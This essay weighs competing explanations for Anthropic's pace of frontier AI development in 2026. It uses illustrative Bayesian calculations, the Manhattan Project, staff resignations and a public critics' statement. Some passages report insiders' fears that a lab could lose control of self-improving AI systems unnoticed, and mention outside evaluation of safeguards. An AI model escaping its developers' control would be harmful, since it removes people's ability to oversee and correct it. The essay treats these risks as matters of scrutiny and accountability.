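On November 30 Anthropic took its first step that directly slows its own development of more powerful models. In the same essay that announced the 14-day wait, Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. The purpose was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

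Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay, because a postponed training run can start later at full strength, but the reassigned researchers are no longer available to speed it up.

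The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but that doesn't prove the delay was good for business. Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and these may have excited investors more than the delay did. Investors might also have welcomed signs of caution from a company whose models had broken into other people's computers, and which a coalition of critics had just called unsafe. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and Anthropic could still lose ground if its competitors keep training. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand, so it could easily afford to wait.

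In November Anthropic slowed down on its own, a month after indicating to investors that it would not. No law or agreement required it to, and there was no sign that its rivals would follow. Its training delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei thinks the law might require before a lab uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. But he said Anthropic might extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

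## What evidence would tell the readings apart

Anthropic's delay until January fits all three readings: the company could be contrite after deceiving itself, relieved because it never wanted to race, or making a sensible move in a strategy that was sound all along. An observation helps to choose between the readings only if some of them make it more likely than others.

An observer can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reading after an event. The observer multiplies each reading's starting probability by how likely the event would be if that reading were true, then divides each result by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

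Suppose an observer considers the self-deception, tragic and strategy readings equally likely, then sees a lab drop a safety pledge under pressure from a rival. With invented figures, the probability of this might be 0.8 for a self-deceived lab, because it can easily persuade itself that staying ahead serves safety, and 0.7 for a lab in a tragic bind. It might be 0.5 under the strategy reading, since even a good strategist may decide that a pledge has stopped being useful. The observer's probabilities for the three readings would then be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, not far from the one third each they started with.

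Now suppose the observer starts again from equal odds and sees the lab keep racing after the pressure has lifted. Under the tragic reading, the probability of this is 0.1, because a lab that raced only because rivals left it no choice should be glad to stop. Under the strategy reading it is 0.2, because a careful lab with a safe lead would usually give up some of that lead to be more cautious. Under the pride reading it is 0.7, because a self-deceived lab will probably find a new reason to continue.

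| | Self-deception | Tragic choice | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of dropping a pledge under pressure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Belief after seeing only that | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Chance of racing on after the pressure lifts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Belief after seeing only that | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Belief after seeing both | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

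The last row assumes that, within each reading, dropping the pledge makes racing on neither more nor less likely.

The example leaves out the cynical reading. Suppose the observer adds it as a fourth, considers all four equally likely at the start, and gives a cynical lab a 0.9 probability of racing on. The same observation then leaves cynicism at 0.47 and self-deception at 0.37. Racing on is therefore good evidence against the two kinder readings, but it does little to distinguish cynicism from self-deception.

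### When the pressure lifts

The Manhattan Project is the best historical case. Many of the physicists who built the American atomic bomb had joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, learned around then that Germany had given up. He decided he no longer had a reason to be there and left before the end of the year. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and his former colleagues tested the bomb in July.

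Accounts of the Manhattan Project usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left it for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, who was also at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 television interview that he'd had a good reason to start, but that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

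The comparison has limits because the war with Japan kept up some of the pressure, and a scientist could honestly have stayed for that reason. Rotblat's case also suggests the 0.1 in the example is too low. If nearly everyone on a big project carries on after the original reason has gone, people who joined reluctantly will often carry on too. Raising that figure to 0.5 and leaving the others unchanged moves belief only to 0.50 for self-deception, 0.36 for tragedy and 0.14 for strategy.

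The pressure on AI labs has never lifted so clearly, but it has eased a few times. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had a lead of several months in February 2026, the same month it limited its promise of delay to times when it had a significant lead. It used some of that lead to hold Mythos back from most customers, as the strategy reading would predict, but it did not slow its own research, which a lab that mainly wanted more time for safety work would have done.

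OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 slightly eased the competitive pressure on its rivals. METR's study of Anthropic covered many of the same weeks, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic slowed down in response. But the pauses were short, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known how long they would last, so even a lab that wanted to stop might have kept going.

A binding limit on every leading lab, verified by outsiders, would be a much better test. If the tragic reading is right, a lab will accept such a limit quickly, even if it loses its lead by doing so. A self-deceived lab will probably support the idea but object to each specific proposal.

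### Rules written in advance

A stopping rule records what a company considered reasonable before it had much to lose by stopping. It is most informative if it has a measurable trigger and somebody outside the company decides when that trigger has been met. Most of the labs' boldest promises had neither. OpenAI, for instance, promised to stop competing with a rival and help it instead, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival deserved its help.

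Companies do need to revise their safety rules, so the timing and direction of a revision are better evidence of motive than the revision itself. A lab following a sound strategy will tighten some rules and loosen others as evidence comes in, and can do much of this before the rules are close to being triggered. If a lab is deceiving itself, its rules should loosen mainly as their triggers approach, each time for a reason that seems good.

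Anthropic may be close to one trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's stock sale filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The institute campaigns against what Anthropic is doing, but the quoted words are the company's. If Anthropic keeps the definition, announces that it has met it and then takes a precaution that hurts the company, the strategy reading will gain support. Changing the definition instead would support the self-deception reading.

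Outsiders also need to know which rule is in force. When an employee's resignation embarrassed Anthropic in September 2026, the company defended its record partly by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes the policy as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. That is broadly correct, but a reader could easily have missed that seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

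The postponed training run could become a decent test, since Amodei has left open an extension beyond January. If Anthropic published beforehand how much progress on security and alignment would be enough, outsiders could compare its decision with that standard.

### Estimates and private papers

If self-interest distorts a leader's judgment, their estimates of risk should drift in the company's favor. On a podcast in 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at between 10% and 25%, and at a conference in September 2025 he said 25%. A year later, two months before the stock sale, he told Anderson Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", as So8res quotes him.

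Although a critic could call that drift, 25% may be exactly what Amodei had in mind when he spoke to Cooper. In the same month, he called for the whole industry to slow down. The questions also differed between occasions. Similarly, The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Evan Hubinger's figure of above 10% referred to future AI that improves itself, and that he considers today's models low risk.

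Asking lab leaders the same questions every year, in the same words, would help. Questions about their own company would reveal more than questions about AI in general, because a self-deceived founder can give an alarming answer about AI and still give flattering answers about the company. Leaders could be asked how likely a catastrophe is if their lab reaches powerful AI first, how likely it is if their closest rival does, and by how many months their lab has shortened the time everyone has to prepare. Asking new recruits the same questions before they start, and again after a year or two of owning stock, would come closer to Babcock and Loewenstein's experiment than anything available now, though recruits may also change their minds for good reasons as they learn more about the company.

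Private documents can distinguish cynicism from the other readings by showing whether people at a lab are more or less worried in private than in public. A cynic would be less worried in private. Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Anthropic was answering, reported the opposite, and if he is right, the fear is real. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible" but that he had heard the same people express fear privately.

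The Future of Life Institute points to a different gap, between Anthropic's warnings and what it has told investors. In 2023 the company warned that using AI in AI research could hasten catastrophe. According to a leaked investor presentation from the same year, it was offering investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces". The contrast is damaging, but it doesn't show that either message was insincere, because a company can believe that something is dangerous and still intend to build it. Investor presentations are also sales documents, and this one may have promised more than the company was doing.

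Leaders' private messages to one another would help more. A strategist's messages should contain estimates and a point at which the plan would have failed. Someone making a tragic choice might admit to colleagues that they were wronging people. Self-deceived leaders would write much the same things in private as they say in public, and would rarely discuss whether they were fit for the job. OpenAI's early emails look rather like that. A lawsuit made those emails public, and nobody has published a comparable collection from DeepMind or Anthropic, so OpenAI may look worse on this test partly because outsiders can read more of its emails.

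### What insiders said in September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, at age 27, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His seven posts on X reached 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

A resignation like this is better evidence than a company's own warning. Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, explains in *The AI safety vibe shift* that when an AI company warns about AI, people can reasonably suspect it of marketing, shifting blame or seeking rules that suit it. None of those motives fits a man who had probably given up millions of dollars and who, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), was leaving the industry altogether.

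Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race to get there first. In his view, people at Anthropic believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

Stanciuc thinks the episode exposes a trap rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes they can stop alone. Much of Coxon's account supports this tragic reading. But Coxon also called entering the endgame "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He thought that rushing alignment would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed, and he was optimistic that labs could coordinate. If they can, Anthropic's staff stay in the race partly because of their own low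 opinion of everyone else. Coxon could report that they hold this opinion, but he couldn't show whether they had ever seriously tested it.

Three days later Joe Benton explained why he, too, had left. He had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, which works on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies are "underinvesting in safety". He added that a company could lose control of its systems, or AI's capabilities could grow explosively there, without the public knowing. As a former safety manager, he is well placed to judge whether safety work has enough resources, though people who run teams usually think their own area deserves more.

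Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. He admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and, as Stanciuc reports, that it was not obviously on course to solve the problem. Saying this publicly about his own employer and field, two months before the company sold its shares, must have been uncomfortable.

The testimony is very strong evidence against the cynical reading of Anthropic's researchers. It is less useful for separating the other readings, because the three men agreed about the danger and differed over what to do about it. If the tragic reading is right, we would expect some insiders to leave and others to stay unhappily. If the strategy reading is right, we would expect Hubinger to stay because he thinks he can do more from inside. All of the testimony is also compatible with self-deception, provided the researchers are deceiving themselves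 about the company and not the technology.

Employees at Google DeepMind have given no public testimony as detailed as this. They may be more content, more discreet or less worried, so the lack of such testimony shouldn't count in DeepMind's favor.

### What evaluators can settle

Outside evaluators can check the facts on which the strategy reading depends, though they can't see motives. That reading holds only if a careful lab is safer than its rivals by enough to outweigh any speed it adds to AI development. METR has examined Anthropic's argument that its risk is low. Examining OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same way would show whether Anthropic's safeguards are at least better than theirs.

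Evaluators can also keep a record of a company's mistakes. Honest mistakes should sometimes make the company look safer than it is and sometimes more dangerous, while motivated reasoning should lead mostly to mistakes that make it look safer. METR has already caught Anthropic counting a missing survey answer as a "no", which made Anthropic's case look better. One such error is almost no evidence of motivated reasoning, but if each error were equally likely to help or hurt the company's case, ten in a row in its favor would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

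That comparison would only be fair if reviewers looked for both kinds of mistake. An evaluator worried about overconfidence will naturally check the reassuring claims first and find the errors there. A lab's response to an error is also evidence. A lab acting strategically should correct the error and recheck the conclusion. If it corrects the error but leaves the conclusion untouched, it may have reached that conclusion some other way.

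### The MisAnthropic Statement

Under Niebuhr's awareness test, an actor who sees the irony of its position responds with either contrition or greater pretension. The test requires someone to put the charge to the actor. A large group did so on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* asserts that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

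The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 within a week. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the mathematician Peter Scholze and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Nate Soares also signed, as did Geoffrey Irving, who had once brought OpenAI's case for scaling to DeepMind.

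Some signers want AI development to stop, while another, Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up. Their differences show that people can object to Anthropic without holding any particular theory of AI risk, but also make the message less clear. Verdon presumably doesn't mind a race, so he and Soares must mainly share a dislike of one company's claim to power. Several signers also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on models that anyone can download.

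The critics disagreed about what kind of fault they had found. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This closely matches the self-deception reading. Tegmark's charge of two faces and the statement's phrase about using safety branding are closer to the cynical reading. If Niebuhr was right that unjust accusations make just ones harder to hear, Tegmark's charge may keep people at Anthropic from listening to Hendrycks's warning.

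The allegations vary in strength. METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace supports the charge of racing, and the company did remove its promise to pause. The word "quietly" fits some earlier policy changes better than this one, which the press covered at the time. The charge about regulation fits the leaked federal draft but omits SB 53, which Anthropic backed when its major rivals would not. The statement also omits business that Anthropic lost on principle, such as its Pentagon contract.

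Ten days after the statement appeared, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's break with the safety movement that had helped create it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company had sought a race to the top, wanted to show that it is possible "to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and remained true to its vision.

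That answer is polite and doesn't treat the critics as malicious, so it is not the hardening that Niebuhr feared. But it concedes nothing. It doesn't mention the critics' central charge, that Anthropic trusts itself too much, or give any reason to think otherwise.

The company's conduct changed that autumn. According to paddo, Amodei said of the resignation in September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for pacing and promised outside evaluators lasting access. After critics attacked the draft bill, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state law. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that the company would delay its next training run.

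Criticism probably affected the timing and perhaps the size of some of these steps, though it is hard to say from outside how much. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention after Coxon's posts, which the executives' own calls for a slowdown then fed. But Amodei had already signed the employees' pacing statement in July, and Newton mentions that OpenAI had put out a weekend's worth of worried posts before Coxon wrote anything. It is also difficult to plan the transfer of more than 100 staff in twelve days, so Anthropic may have been preparing its November measures before the statement appeared.

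For Niebuhr's purposes, it matters more whether Anthropic gave up any claim to special trust. It gave up a little by letting METR publish findings that Anthropic cannot veto. It has barely moved on the central claim in the dispute, that safety requires Anthropic to be in front. In October Amodei took responsibility for the company's remark about second place but kept the belief behind it. He agreed with the whistleblower, which paddo takes to mean that "the disagreement was never about the facts".

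Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, has said he would be satisfied if Anthropic immediately stopped its drive for recursive self-improvement and pressed for laws that bind its competitors to do the same. So far the company has postponed one training run until January, promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop stronger ones, and asked for laws that slow everyone down, which is well short of what he wants. A company could refuse to stop for sound strategic reasons, so refusing doesn't prove self-deception. But it would be informative if Anthropic said what evidence would persuade it to accept second place.

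### What can mislead an observer

An expensive precaution is a costly signal of sincerity only if it costs the lab more than it brings in. Suppose a precaution costs a lab C and brings it commercial benefits worth B, such as easier hiring and fewer lawsuits. A lab that cares only about profit will take the precaution when B is greater than C. A sincere lab, which also values the added safety at V, will take it when B + V is greater than C. So the lab's choice reveals its motive only when C lies between B and B + V. Below that range both kinds of lab take the precaution, and above it neither does.

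If Anthropic's race to the top succeeds in making customers and recruits reward safety, B rises, and more of a lab's careful conduct becomes what a selfish company would do anyway. A lab's good behavior therefore reveals less about its motives as the strategy succeeds.

A company can also benefit from breaking a promise. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thinks Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because the "veneer of safety" no longer served its interests. She calls the change a strategic announcement "to show that they're open for business". Her explanation is possible, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms within weeks of the change, which would be odd for a company trying to attract business.

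People within a lab may also have different motives, though observers tend to speak of it as if it had one mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the time it went public, and former staff told her that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Hubinger's candor is evidence of only one person's views. The seven co-founders, who control the vote on general matters, may see things differently. Motives also differed at Los Alamos. Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. If Rotblat remembered correctly, Groves did not share many of the scientists' aim of beating Germany to the bomb.

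The arithmetic above assumes that exactly one reading is true and stays true. A lab might have begun with a sound strategy in 2021 and deceived itself by 2026, in which case evidence from 2026 is of little use in judging its founding. More than one reading can also be true at once, as when a leader faces a real dilemma and is vain about being the right person to handle it. An observer can address both problems by judging one decision at a time and allowing for a combination of readings.

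Counting the same evidence twice is an easier mistake to make. If the observer in the example sees a lab drop three pledges and treats each as separate evidence, the observer's belief in self-deception rises from 0.33 to 0.52. But the three decisions may have a single cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, giving companies a reason to loosen them further. If dropping the first pledge made it nearly certain that the lab would drop the other two, the observer's belief should have risen only to 0.40.

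The outcome will provide little evidence about whether the strategy was sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic is 20%, and that its existence either lowers this to 19.8% or raises it to 20.2%. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then sees no catastrophe, should raise their belief that Anthropic helped from 50% to only 50.1%. Even if a careful lab had cut the risk from 20% to 5%, a safe outcome would be just 1.19 times as likely with the lab as without it. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so comparing how many each lab has, and how it responds, would provide much more evidence than waiting for the final outcome.
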